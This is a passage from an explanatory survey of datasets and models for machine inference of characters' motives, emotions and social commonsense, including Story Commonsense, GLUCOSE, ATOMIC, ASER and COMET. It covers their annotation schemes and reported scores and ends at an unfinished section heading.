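The gold answer is still weakly supported. A motive counts as correct if two of the three workers chose it, and an emotion if its average rating is high enough. If two workers say that the narrator took in the cousin for the sake of family and the third says social contact, a model that answers "contact" is marked wrong. If all three choose different motives, there is no correct motive. The Story Cloze Test avoided this problem by excluding every item on which people disagreed. Rashkin and colleagues kept the disagreement, which is more faithful to how people read, but their data may count a model's answer as an error even when a sensible reader gave the same answer.

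### What the first models could do

The main task gives a model a sentence and a character and asks for the right labels from one of the lists. Accuracy would be a poor measure, because a model that never chose any label would be right most of the time. Researchers therefore use F1, which combines *precision* (P), the share of the model's chosen labels that are correct, with *recall* (R), the share of correct labels that it found:

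F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best of the 2018 models for labelling characters with Maslow's needs had an F1 of 35, compared with 13 for choosing each label by coin toss. Its recall was 44% and its precision was 29%, so about seven in ten of the needs it assigned did not match the gold labels.

Models predicted motives and emotions better when they were also given the earlier sentences about each character. In a story about a cancelled flight, a model given only the current sentence predicted the same feelings for the passenger, his wife and the pilot. With the earlier sentences, the model correctly predicted that the couple would be sad and the pilot would have no reaction. Training first on the free-text explanations also helped. For one network, earlier sentences raised the Maslow score from 29.0 to 32.5, and the explanations raised it to 34.6.

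The models did best on physiological needs, food and joy. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that food is easy because it involves a small set of concrete actions, such as cooking and eating. Honour and idealism, the motives nearest to morality, are much rarer. Each applies in less than 1% of cases, so a model that never predicted them would score almost as well overall.

In a second task, the model matches a worker's own explanation to a label. This should be far easier than working from the story, since the worker has already stated the motive. A simple program that weighted words by how distinctive they were scored 64.8 on Maslow's needs, 48.6 on Reiss's motives and 53.4 on Plutchik's emotions. These modest scores suggest that the program was crude, the labels were noisy, or both.

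In the last task, the model writes the explanation itself. The researchers scored each explanation by how close its words were in meaning to a worker's. For emotions, the best model scored 54.0, while an explanation drawn at random from other cases scored 40.2. For motives, the scores were 58.8 and 56.0, so the best model barely improved on a random explanation.

### Later models

Pretrained language models such as BERT soon did better. Lee, Pacheco and Goldwasser (2021), in *Modeling Human Mental States with an Entity-based Narrative Graph*, linked each mention of a character to that character's other appearances and to neighbouring events, so that a model could use the whole story. The table gives the best F1 for each list, sometimes from different versions of the same model.

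| | Maslow | Reiss | Plutchik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.0 | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| Best model of Rashkin and colleagues | 35.2 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| Best model of Lee and colleagues | 48.5 | 37.2 | 60.0 |

Much of the progress on emotions came from using the fact that some tend to occur together and others exclude one another. *Modeling Label Semantics for Predicting Emotional Reactions* (Gaonkar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) reports that joy went with trust in the gold labels and seldom with sadness. Using such patterns raised the model's F1 from 61.0 to 65.9. Lee and colleagues forbade their model to combine a positive emotion with a negative one, which raised its score by seven points. The rule works on short, simple stories, but it prevents a model from recognising mixed feelings, such as those of a father who is proud and sad when his daughter leaves home.

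Gaonkar and colleagues' 65.9 and Lee and colleagues' 60.0 aren't directly comparable, because the two teams counted the workers' votes differently. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt Gaonkar and colleagues' method and counted votes as Rashkin's team had, it scored 50.7. They attribute the gap mainly to the counting and to having tuned the model less. They found a larger gap for Paul and Frank's *Ranking and Selecting Multi-Hop Knowledge Paths to Better Predict Human Needs* (2019), which drew on a general knowledge graph. Its published Maslow score was 59.8, but the rebuilt version scored 33.5. Counting can't explain that gap, because both teams accepted a need if two workers chose it. A difference of a few points between papers on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

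Researchers have since applied similar labels to new material. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) has 600 multiple-choice questions about the motives and likely actions of people in 200 situations, each with a short profile of the person. GPT-4o scored highest, at 80.9%. Ten of the stronger models averaged lowest on love and belonging, at 68%, and highest on physiological needs, at 79%.

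Yong and colleagues also examined GPT-4o's mistakes and concluded that it is too idealistic, because it tends to predict that people will follow social norms or moral codes. If so, its predictions mix up what people will do with what they ought to do. Their main example is less convincing than the general claim. A country singer who is close to her community has been touring barbecue restaurants, and the question is what she will do next and why. GPT-4o chose a concert to raise money for local causes, while the gold answer is that she writes a ballad about the barbecue. The ballad fits the details better, but a benefit concert is also plausible for such a singer.

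*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) labels characters' motives in stories told in pictures and text, using eight Maslow-style levels of need and Reiss's original 16 desires. In one story, Debbie reaches for her phone at a formal dinner, apparently out of curiosity. Later pictures show her looking at family photographs, which makes loneliness the best explanation. Among the models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, the best F1 for naming the needs directly was 63, compared with 82 for people. For the 16 desires, it was 48, compared with 74. The models usually erred by adding motives. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast added a wrong motive nearly three times as often as they missed a right one. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

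The annotators of this benchmark agreed far more than the Mechanical Turk workers had. Three graduate students reached between 0.75 and 0.81 on Fleiss's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. A researcher with a psychology background had taught them the categories, and they had received feedback on their first 100 answers. Some of the disagreement in Story Commonsense was therefore probably due to inexperience. But training can also teach people to make the same arbitrary choices. Three other graduate students who took the test gave exactly the gold set of labels 61% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. That measure is strict, since one extra label counts as a failure, but the scores suggest that even here the gold answers are not the only reasonable ones.

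### Recording causes instead of categories

A label like "stability" names a motive without saying how it leads to an action. Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020), in *GLUCOSE*, asked workers to write out the causes and effects of a sentence. In their example, a car turns in front of a boy called Gage, who swerves on his bike, falls off and skins his knee. For the sentence in which he swerves, a worker wrote two versions of his motive:

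- *Specific statement:* Gage wants safety, and this causes or enables him to turn his bike.
- *General rule:* Someone wants safety, and this causes or enables them to move away from something dangerous.

Each sentence has ten such slots. Five cover what led to the event: an earlier event, a motive or emotion, a location, a possession, and any other condition. The other five cover what followed: a later event, an emotion, and changes in location, possession or anything else. Workers filled in 4.5 slots on average and left the rest blank as not applicable. They had to pass a test before starting, and an expert reviewed their work. The collection has about 335,000 pairs of a statement and a rule, from 4,881 stories simple enough for children of five to eight.

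The paired form has two advantages for studying norms. It links each motive to its effects within one story, whereas ATOMIC lists possible motives and effects without a story to connect them. The general rule also applies to a kind of situation, as a norm does, but it only describes what tends to happen. "Someone who wants to stay seated looks away from a person who needs the seat" could be a good GLUCOSE rule, even though it describes what the norm forbids.

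Three experienced workers then rated how well models could fill the slots for new stories, on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, averaged 1.0 for motives and 0.6 for resulting emotions when it simply continued the text. After fine-tuning on GLUCOSE, it averaged 2.3 and 2.4. T5, which could process the whole story at once, did better overall and came close to people on many of the slots, though it was weaker at general rules than at specific statements. However, Mostafazadeh and colleagues chose only test cases where three workers had given nearly the same answer, so these scores are for the cases where the answer was least in doubt.

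### Are these the right categories?

GLUCOSE shows that researchers can record motives without a theory of human needs. Its workers chose among simple verbs such as "want", "like" and "feel" and completed the sentence themselves. This somewhat strengthens the objection that Story Commonsense depends on contested psychology. Psychologists have long disputed Maslow's claim that people satisfy their needs in a fixed order. Many also see his ideal of personal growth as a product of individualist societies.

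The dispute over the order of the needs matters little here, because the annotators only had to say which need an action served. Chung and colleagues take much the same view in their own benchmark, describing the two theories as "operational taxonomies rather than exhaustive theories".

The choice of categories is harder to defend. Suppose a young woman turns down a job abroad because her parents expect her to look after them. An annotator could label her motive as family, honour or approval, which would imply that she is affectionate, principled or anxious to please. Readers from a culture that regards care for parents as an ordinary duty might find all three slightly wrong. Whoever drew up the list has then limited the motives a machine can learn to assign her. Recruiting annotators from other backgrounds would not be enough to solve this, since they would have to choose from the same list.

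Fixed labels are still useful because researchers can count them, compare models on them and find out, for example, that models recognise hunger better than affection. Free text is much harder to score, as the results for generated motives showed. It makes sense to use the labels for sorting and measuring, and the workers' own words when it matters why a character acted.

Mistakes of this kind do limited harm in stories about everyday life. Chung and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to infer real people's motives in hiring, education, policing or surveillance, where someone could lose a job because a model picked the wrong label.

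## How does ATOMIC write social expectations down as if-then rules?

The motives and emotions in Story Commonsense belong to particular stories, so a machine can't use them to look up why the characters in a new story acted. But small events, such as drinking coffee, giving presents or calling the police, recur across stories. Researchers in Seattle therefore took events out of their stories and asked people about each one separately. They published a small collection, Event2Mind, and then a much larger one, ATOMIC.

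For *Event2Mind*, Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) gathered 24,716 short phrases, such as "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee", more than half of them from ROCStories. For each phrase, three Mechanical Turk workers said whether PersonX caused the event on purpose and, if so, why. They also wrote how PersonX would feel afterwards, and how anyone else affected would feel. For the cup of coffee, they gave intentions such as "to wake up" and reactions such as "alert", and left other people's reactions blank. For "It starts snowing", which has no PersonX, the researchers asked only how other people would feel.

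The workers judged that PersonX acted willingly in 86% of the events and that 26% involved other people. Their agreement on these yes-or-no questions was moderate, averaging 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Rashkin and colleagues considered this acceptable because several answers can be right. For instance, a person may feel relieved, stressed or both after a test.

They also trained a model on the collection and applied it to 772 film scripts. The model more often inferred motives involving friends and family from women's actions, and motives involving achievement, anger or death from men's. It received only phrases like "PersonX sits on PersonX's bed", without names or pronouns, so the difference came from what the scriptwriters gave the characters to do.

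### Nine relations for one event

Event2Mind has three types of inference, which cover the actor's intention, the actor's reaction and the reaction of others. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) increased the number to nine. It stores each inference as an *if-then triple*, made up of an event, a type of relation and the inferred phrase. For example, the triple "X pays Y a compliment", reaction of others, "flattered" means that if X pays Y a compliment, Y will probably feel flattered. A large collection of such triples, linked through shared phrases, is a *knowledge graph*.

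In the relation names, "x" stands for the person who acts and "o" for others. The questions in the table follow *Don't Lose Yourself! Empathetic Response Generation via Explicit Self-Other Awareness* (2022). The answers come from *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020), which covers all nine relations for a single event.

| Relation | Question | Answer for "X gives Y gifts" |
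|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why does X do it? | to be thoughtful |
| xNeed | What does X need to do first? | buy the presents |
| xAttr | How would people describe X? | generous |
| xEffect | What happens to X as a result? | gets hugged |
| xWant | What would X want to do next? | hug Y |
| xReact | How does X feel afterwards? | good about themselves |
| oReact | How do others feel afterwards? | appreciated |
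| oWant | What would others want to do next? | open the gift |
| oEffect | What happens to others as a result? | blush |

Some of these relations are easy to confuse. An xIntent is a wish X has before acting, while an xWant is a wish X has afterwards. Hugging Y is an xWant because X would choose to do it, but getting hugged is an xEffect because somebody else does it to X.

Sap and colleagues sort the relations by whether they concern a cause or an effect, X or others, and something voluntary or involuntary. The relation xAttr is neither a cause nor an effect, so it has a separate column here.

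| | Cause | Effect | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, voluntary | xIntent, xNeed | xWant | (empty) |
| X, involuntary | (empty) | xEffect, xReact | xAttr |
| Others, voluntary | (empty) | oWant | (empty) |
| Others, involuntary | (empty) | oEffect, oReact | (empty) |

The researchers left out combinations that seemed unlikely to produce anything people would anticipate. For example, they did not ask what others did to cause the event, because usually only X causes it.

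This leaves no natural place for some ordinary causes. X may give Y gifts because it is Y's birthday, which is neither X's intention nor something X had to do first. Dana's broken leg raises the same problem, because ATOMIC has no relation for involuntary causes.

### How the researchers built the graph

Sap and colleagues started with 24,313 common event phrases drawn from stories, blogs, books, Google's counts of short word sequences (n-grams), and Wiktionary's idioms. If a verb and its object did not occur together often enough, they replaced the object with a blank, as in "drinks ___ in the morning".

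They also replaced people with variables so an inference about one person would apply to anyone. This can make a phrase ambiguous, since "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" describe different events. Three workers decided which readings made sense, and the researchers kept those that at least two accepted.

Workers on Mechanical Turk answered the questions in four tasks: one for intentions and reactions, one for needs and wants, one for effects, and one for descriptions of X. Up to three workers answered each question in their own words, and each could give up to four answers. When a question might not apply, they first said whether it did. For example, "PersonX sees PersonX's house" has no consequences for anyone else.

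A cell without an answer can therefore mean two things. In Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for An Atlas of Machine Commonsense for If-Then Reasoning*, "none" means that a worker said there was no answer, and an empty list means that the worker did not annotate that relation. The card's example, the fragment "PersonX uses PersonX's ___ to obtain", has answers for xIntent, xReact and oReact and empty lists for the other six relations. Those three relations made up the first task, so the row probably holds the answers of one worker who did only that task. It would be wrong to read the empty lists as "no effect".

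The designers chose free text because a long list of categories would take workers time to learn and would limit what they could express. The tutorial slides *Commonsense resources* add that people without special training can write in plain language, and that different phrasings capture finer differences in meaning. The designers asked people for this knowledge instead of extracting it from existing texts because of *reporting bias*, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

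The finished graph has 877,108 triples, or about 36 for each event. Only 47,356 of its 309,515 different phrases appear more than once. The other 85% or so each appear in a single triple, so ATOMIC is more like a list of answers about separate events than a dense network.

To check the answers, the researchers took 100 events and asked five workers to select the inferences that seemed valid. The workers accepted 86.2% on average, ranging from 78.4% for descriptions of X to 95.2% for X's reaction.

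### Why a triple is not a fact

Each triple records only that somebody thought an inference likely, although people often call the triples if-then rules. The 86.2% is the share of inferences that other people found sensible, so it doesn't measure how often the inferences come true. Raters could reasonably accept "gets hugged" as a result of giving gifts even if most givers receive only thanks.

Hwang and colleagues later had raters label triples as either "always or often" true or "sometimes or likely" true. Most of the social triples that passed received the weaker label. They concluded that most of the knowledge in their graph is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it, like a reader's first guess about Dana's motive.

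ATOMIC can also contain opposite inferences about the same event. For "Person X puts Person X's trust in Person Y", *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering* (2019) includes both "gets relieved" and "Is betrayed" among its examples of effects on X. Either can be right, depending on whether Y is honest. The designers wanted this variety and asked for answers that covered several possible situations. But neither triple records whether Y is honest, so a program that finds both cannot choose between them.

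This problem arises because workers saw each event without a story around it. Rashkin and colleagues had limited their phrases to two to four content words, to keep them general enough to apply widely and concrete enough for people to label. ATOMIC follows their definition of an event. Researchers can reuse the triples because the events are so short, but short events also leave out details that decide which inference applies, such as whether a person who stays seated has a broken leg.

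The word "others" also covers people who may react differently. When X calls the police, others "feel worried" and "want to dispatch some officers". The first answer may describe the neighbours, while the second can only describe whoever takes the call. On the bus, "others" would include both the old man, who may feel slighted, and the passengers, who disapprove on his behalf. To learn a norm, a machine would need to distinguish their reactions, because a person who loses by an act may resent it even if it breaks no norm.

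### What ATOMIC 2020 added

Two years later, Hwang and colleagues released a larger version, ATOMIC 2020, with 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. It keeps the nine social relations and nearly all the original triples. Of the 14 new relations, seven concern physical things, such as what people use an object for, and seven concern how events relate to each other.

One new relation, HinderedBy, covers what might prevent an event and has more than 100,000 triples. The researchers turned each event into a wish, such as "X wants to adopt a cat", and asked workers why X might not manage it. X might be allergic to cats, there might be no pet shops nearby, or the landlord might forbid pets. The last answer is a rule of conduct, but it appears here only as an obstacle to X's plans.

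HinderedBy can record that a broken leg prevents someone from giving up a seat. But it does not change the triples for staying seated, so a program would still have to combine the two pieces of knowledge. Another new relation, xReason, covers causes other than intentions. For example, X may walk because the car has broken down. xReason is the right relation for Dana's leg, but it has only 334 triples.

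The purpose of the graph changed too. Hwang and colleagues argued that no collection written by hand could cover every situation, so they also wanted to use theirs to train language models to produce inferences about new events. They therefore concentrated on knowledge that such models were likely to lack. They took only 172,000 of the 3.4 million English entries in ConceptNet, an older graph of mostly dictionary-like relations between words. They left out relations such as synonyms, which a language model can easily supply.

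Raters accepted 91.3% of a sample from the new graph and 88.5% of a sample from the old one, a difference that was not statistically significant. For xEffect, they accepted less from the new graph (80.8%) than from the old one (87.2%). Differences of a few points between samples mean little, since the two graphs share most of their social triples.

### Extracting relations from text with ASER

Paying people to write triples limits the size of a graph. For *ASER* (activities, states, events and their relations), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) instead extracted relations automatically from reviews, news, Wikipedia, online discussions, film subtitles and books, totalling about 11 billion words and punctuation marks.

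1. A program analyses the grammar of each sentence and uses 14 patterns to find short clauses, such as "I am hungry" and "I have lunch".
2. It looks for connecting words that nearly always signal the same relation. "So that" is useful because it signals a result, but "while" can signal several relations, so the researchers left it out.
3. A classifier learns from these clear cases and labels further pairs of clauses when it is confident enough. It then trains on the enlarged set and repeats the process.

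After ten rounds, the classifier had found four times as many relations, though their accuracy had fallen from 92.3% to 86.5%. These figures are for a core version, which leaves out clauses that appear only once. The full graph has 64 million relations between 194 million clauses, with an estimated accuracy of 84.3%.

ASER also counts how often each relation occurs, so a program can calculate how likely one event is to follow from another:

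P(E₂ | E₁, R) = f(E₁, R, E₂) / Σ f(E₁, R, E′)

Here E₁ and E₂ are events, R is a relation, and f is the number of times the texts connect the two events by R. The sum covers every event E′ that the texts connect to E₁ by R. In one small example, the event after "I make a call" is "I go" with probability 0.6 and "I depart away" with probability 0.4. ATOMIC's triples have no such probabilities, so a program can't use them to tell a common effect from a rare one. However, ASER's probabilities are based on what people write, and reporting bias can make them poor estimates of what people do.

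ASER's 15 relation types also differ in kind from ATOMIC's nine, because they describe how clauses fit together, for instance as a reason, a result or a contrast. "I stayed in my seat because I was injured" and "I stayed in my seat because I wanted to rest" both count as giving a reason. ASER can therefore record involuntary causes, which ATOMIC's relations leave out, but it does not mark which reasons are intentions.

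The extracted clauses also keep pronouns such as "I" and "you" where ATOMIC has PersonX. A later version, *ASER* (2021), groups events under more general concepts, which creates more links between them. Extraction provides far more material at lower cost, but ATOMIC is better for finding out what a person wanted and how others felt.

### What "lawful" and "caring" add

ATOMIC's relation xAttr records how a person comes across. Someone who pays a compliment is "caring" or "flattering", and someone who calls the police is "lawful" or "responsible". In an example from Hwang and colleagues, someone who steals a car may seem "evil". Many of these words both describe and evaluate a person. Others are closer to plain description, such as "old" for someone who runs out of steam.

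The triple about the car thief may be a prediction that people will call the thief evil, or it may be the worker's own *evaluative judgment*, a verdict that an act is right, wrong, good or bad. The wording of the relation favours the prediction. Sap and colleagues define it as how the subject of an event is "described or perceived", and raters of ATOMIC 2020 saw the phrase "X is seen as". But the workers did not survey anybody, and the easiest way for them to guess how people would describe a thief was to describe him themselves. We cannot tell from the data which meaning a worker had in mind.

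The designers included xAttr because people who observe an event also infer what sort of person is involved. Someone who repels an attack, for example, might seem strong, skilled and brave. The designers also kept violent and problematic events so that machines could learn what such events imply. In a note reproduced on Hugging Face, they call these implications "probably negative but still important".

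When Hwang and colleagues later tested a sample from the original graph, raters accepted 91.0% of the xAttr triples, more than for most of the other social relations. Despite the low acceptance of xAttr in the original check, these ratings do not support the idea that people dispute such verdicts more than other inferences. Raters may have found it easier to accept that X "is seen as" evil than that X is evil.

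The lack of context matters more for these verdicts than for most other inferences. Someone might steal a car to take an injured child to hospital, but a worker who sees only "X steals a car" has no reason to think of that. The worker then judges X's character from a single act, without knowing the circumstances that might excuse it.

About one in six triples in ATOMIC is an xAttr, which complicates the argument that machines need social commonsense before they can learn norms. If a model gets better at recognising bad behaviour after training on ATOMIC, it might have learned to work out what people intend and whom they hurt, or it might have learned from the workers' xAttr answers that car thieves are evil. Researchers could test this by training a second model without xAttr, although the other relations would still contain some value judgements. In Event2Mind, workers gave "to be civilized"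 as one intention for reporting something to the police.

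## Can models produce sound inferences about events they have not seen?

ATOMIC covers about 24,000 events, so new stories will often contain events it lacks. Sap and colleagues trained neural networks on the graph to generate inferences about events outside it. Other researchers soon did the same with pretrained language models, and in 2021 one team used a language model to generate a new graph. All these models date from 2018 to 2022 and are much weaker than current ones.

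### The first models

In the first networks, an encoder turned an event, such as "PersonX bakes bread", into a list of numbers, and a decoder generated an answer for one relation word by word from those numbers. In the simplest design, each of ATOMIC's nine relations had its own encoder and decoder. In three other designs, similar relations shared an encoder so that training on one could help with another.

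Sap and colleagues held back a tenth of the events for testing. They kept events with the same first two content words in the same set, so a network could not train on "PersonX bakes bread" and then be tested on "PersonX bakes bread for a friend". For 100 test events, each network generated its ten most likely answers for every relation, and five workers marked the ones that made sense. The table gives the percentage of answers they accepted.

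| | All nine relations | X's reaction | Others' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder for each relation | 45.3% | 63.6% | 32.9% |
| Encoders shared by voluntary and involuntary relations | 47.9% | 71.2% | 36.0% |
| Encoders shared by relations about X and about others | 46.4% | 66.4% | 33.8% |
| Encoders shared by causes and effects | 46.8% | 72.2% | 34.5% |
| People's answers in ATOMIC | 86.2% | 95.2% | 86.1% |

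More than half of the networks' answers made no sense to the workers. For "PersonX leaves without PersonY", the best network predicted that Y would "cry" or "miss PersonX", but also that Y would "be killed" or "have a good time".

The networks were about twice as good at inferring the reaction of the person who acts as they were at inferring the reactions of others. This is a serious weakness for learning norms. In the story of Dana on the bus, such a model might infer that Dana feels uncomfortable but miss the passengers' disapproval, which is the main evidence that she has broken a rule.

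### COMET

Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, replaced these networks with GPT, an early pretrained language model, and turned each triple into a sequence of words for it to continue. The event comes first, followed by some filler symbols, a symbol for the relation, and the inference:

> PersonX goes to the mall | xIntent | to buy clothes

During fine-tuning, the model adjusts its internal numbers to reduce a *loss*, which measures how improbable it found the correct inference:

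loss = −Σ log P(wₜ | event, relation, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the word at position t of the inference, and the sum covers only its words. The model therefore learns to complete triples rather than to write events. In an invented example, the model gives "to" a probability of 0.5, then "buy" 0.4 and "clothes" 0.5. The probability of the whole phrase is 0.1, and the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If further training raises the phrase's probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7.

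After training, the model receives only an event and a relation. For "X murders Y's wife" and xWant (what X would want to do next), one of its published outputs is "to hide the body", which is plausible. The simplest way to produce such an answer is *greedy decoding*, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. It might begin with "to", add that to the sequence, calculate the probabilities again and choose "hide", and continue until the answer is complete. The model also made mistakes, such as answering that someone who spoils a person rotten does so "to be mean".

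To get several answers, Bosselut and colleagues used *beam search*, which keeps several promising sequences at each step instead of one. When COMET gave ten answers for each relation, workers accepted 56.5% of them, compared with 47.9% for the best earlier network. When COMET used greedy decoding to give only one answer, workers accepted 77.5%, not far below the 86.2% for people's answers. A model's first answer was usually its best, so the 56.5% and 77.5% figures describe different uses of COMET.

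Most of the improvement over the earlier networks came from GPT's previous training. A model of the same design trained on ATOMIC alone scored 49.5% with ten answers. Although all the test events were new to COMET, more than 90% of the inferences it wrote for them also appeared in its training data. It had mostly learned which familiar phrases suit an unfamiliar event. That may be enough for inferring feelings, since "happy" and "grateful" suit many events.

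COMET's results also help explain the low scores for others' reactions. When it gave ten answers, it scored 76% for X's reaction and 38% for others'. Bosselut and colleagues point out that many events affect nobody else, so the right answer is "none". A model can give that answer only once in a list of ten, so the other nine count as wrong.

This could have a large effect. Suppose COMET were equally good at both kinds of reaction, but "none" was right for 58% of the events. It would score at most 10% on those events and 76% on the rest, so its overall score for others would be about 0.58 × 10% + 0.42 × 76% = 38%, which is the score it got. The 58% is invented, but the workers for Event2Mind had judged that only 26% of their events involved other people.

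Greedy decoding avoids the problem because it gives only one answer. With it, COMET scored 92% for X's reaction and 70% for others' reactions, a gap of 22 points, compared with 9 points for people's answers. Some of the accepted answers may have been "none", which shows little knowledge of how others feel. COMET was therefore probably worse at inferring others' reactions than X's, though by less than its ten-answer scores suggest. The same is probably true of the first networks, since they were given the same test.

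### Does training on a graph add knowledge?

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, GPT2-XL and BART, on ATOMIC 2020 and compared them with GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), more than 400 times as many as BART. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, and gave it only five examples of each relation before it answered.

| Model | Preparation | Accepted by raters |
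|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | None | 36.6% |
| GPT-3 | Five examples of each relation | 73.0% |
| GPT2-XL | Fine-tuned on the graph | 72.5% |
| BART | Fine-tuned on the graph | 84.5% |
| BART without pretraining | Trained on the graph alone | 54.9% |

These scores cover all 23 relations, including those about physical objects, so they do not measure social commonsense alone. Some of the social answers were quite perceptive. When X loses Y's wallet, the fine-tuned GPT2-XL predicted that X would want "to apologize", while BART answered "to find the wallet". The apology is more informative about the relationship, since people usually apologise when they think someone has a reason to complain.

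Hwang and colleagues took BART's lead over GPT-3 as evidence that carefully collected knowledge was still valuable. But they also asked whether the graph had given the models new facts or only a way to express knowledge they already had. None of the test events appeared in the training triples, so much of the models' knowledge about them must have come from ordinary text. The researchers suggested that COMET's training might be better described as learning an "interface" to this knowledge.

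GPT-3's score supports that suggestion. Five examples can show a model what kind of answer to give but can't teach it what usually follows from thousands of other events, so GPT-3 must already have had most of the knowledge it used. The results for HinderedBy, the relation for what might prevent an event, also support it. Raters accepted only 1.3% of the answers from GPT2-XL without fine-tuning, compared with 85% of those from fine-tuned BART. GPT2-XL was probably giving the wrong kind of answer.

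BART also learned from the graph itself, since it reached 54.9% without any pretraining. It may have learned common patterns, for instance that people who receive help feel grateful. Learning such patterns depends on good examples. When the researchers fine-tuned BART on TransOMCS, a much larger graph that a program had extracted from text, raters accepted only 24% of its answers to test items from that graph.

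### Having a language model write the graph

If GPT-3 already held much of this knowledge, researchers could ask it to write the triples. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, did so in five steps:

1. GPT-3 reads ten example events at a time, drawn from a set of 100, and writes more. This produces 165,000 different events.
2. A smaller version of GPT-3 writes ten inferences for each event and each of seven relations. After the researchers remove duplicates and fragments, 6.46 million triples remain.
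3. People judge a sample of 10,000 triples. The researchers use 8,000 of these judgements to train a *critic*, a classifier that predicts whether a person would accept a triple.
4. The critic scores the whole collection, and the researchers discard the triples with the lowest scores.
5. They fine-tune GPT2-XL, the "student", on the triples that are left.

The critic removed contradictions, such as the claim that X is wearing a shirt because X can't find it, and odd events, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath". The remaining triples got better as the researchers discarded more.

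| Graph | Triples | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020, same seven relations | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| GPT-3's triples, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| After light filtering | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| After the strictest filtering | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

After the strictest filtering, GPT-3's graph was still four times as large as the human-written one, and raters accepted a larger share of it. West and colleagues estimated that generating the triples cost about $6,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for the human-written ones.

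Raters accepted 87.5% of the student's answers after it had trained on the strictly filtered graph, compared with 81.5% when the same model had trained on ATOMIC 2020. GPT-3 scored 73.3%, although it was about 100 times as large. The critic explains part of the student's lead, because it removed many of GPT-3's mistakes from the training data. But a student trained on the unfiltered triples still outscored GPT-3, at 78.4%. West and colleagues suggest that specializing in a single task may have helped.

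The 81.5% figure is for the same kind of model that scored 72.5% in the earlier test by Hwang and colleagues. West and colleagues used fewer relations and collected new ratings, so scores from the two studies can't be compared.

The new graph has a large gap in its social commonsense. Six of its relations concern X and the seventh is HinderedBy, so none records how other people feel, what they want or what happens to them. Some of this information appears indirectly. For example, the graph includes the inference that if X steals his grandfather's sword, X "is punished by his grandfather". A machine could learn from this that people punish theft. But the graph has no relation for the grandfather's anger, or for the sympathy of a relative who thinks the punishment too harsh.

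The graph's descriptions of X's own feelings are also repetitive. Its roughly one million triples for X's reaction use only about 2,000 different phrases, while ATOMIC 2020 has 12,000 in about 62,000 such triples. West and colleagues conclude that their graph is more diverse than the human one, which is true by their overall measures, but the human answers about feelings are far more varied.

### Inferences that fit the story

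All these models interpret each event in isolation, as ATOMIC's workers did. *Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory* (Gabriel, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) describes a story in which the water bill at Ella's house has been high and Ella walks around the property. A model that receives only the sentence about the walk infers that she wanted to "admire the view", but a reader who knows about the bill will guess that she is looking for a leak.

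Gabriel and colleagues developed ParaCOMET to deal with this. They needed examples of inferences that fit whole stories, but paying people to write enough of them would have been expensive, so they used COMET to generate candidates for each sentence of the ROCStories. They then used a language model to measure how probable the text was with each candidate inserted after its sentence, and kept the candidates that fitted best. In another version, they took the candidates directly from ATOMIC.

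They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the results, giving it the whole story and markers for the sentence and relation in question. Some versions also had a memory for earlier inferences about the same story. If the model had already inferred that Ella wanted to find out why her bill was high, it could use that inference to explain her walk.

Workers rated inferences from 56 stories and found 64% of COMET's at least plausible, compared with 74% for ParaCOMET and 77% for its version with a memory. The difference was larger on 111 cases from personal blog posts, at 48% for COMET and 70% for ParaCOMET. In one post, a radio station gets replacements for internet equipment that lightning destroyed. The motive COMET inferred was "to be a good cook", while ParaCOMET's was "to have better internet".

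Plausible inferences can still conflict with the story. According to an automatic check, the ParaCOMET version that workers found most plausible contradicted 45% of the stories, compared with 49% for COMET using the same decoding method. The lowest rate for any version was 41%. The improvement was small, and the checking program may have misclassified some stories because it was trained to compare pairs of single sentences.

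ParaCOMET's training examples also had a weakness that matters for judging conduct. The researchers used the whole story to filter proposed effects, but only the sentence in question and those before it to filter intentions. If a later sentence reveals that Dana's leg is in plaster, the filter could still keep "to avoid offering her seat" as an example of a good inference. The model receives the later sentence, but such examples would teach it to ignore that evidence about her motive.

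In *ComFact*, Gao, Hwang and colleagues (2022) examined a different method, in which a program looks up existing triples that match a story. They matched sentences from ROCStories with ATOMIC 2020 and asked two workers whether each triple was relevant. When the program matched words, both workers called 59% of the triples irrelevant and 26% "always relevant". They were split or less certain about the rest. Matching by meaning raised the "always relevant" share only to 32%.

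The irrelevant matches could be absurd, as when someone in a conversation wished a medical student good luck and matching on the word "good" retrieved the claim that good is useful for destroying evil. Gao and colleagues trained models to select relevant triples. This raised F1 by an average of 34.6 points over simple matching across four collections of stories and dialogues, but the models still did worse than people.

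The workers first saw each sentence alone, then with the sentences before it, and finally with those after it. Of the ROCStories triples finally judged always relevant, 80% had seemed so from the single sentence, 10% needed the earlier sentences, and 10% needed the later ones. These figures could understate how much context matters, because triples that both workers accepted at first skipped the later rounds, but the researchers found that more context rarely changed such verdicts.

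### Would a current model gain from a graph?

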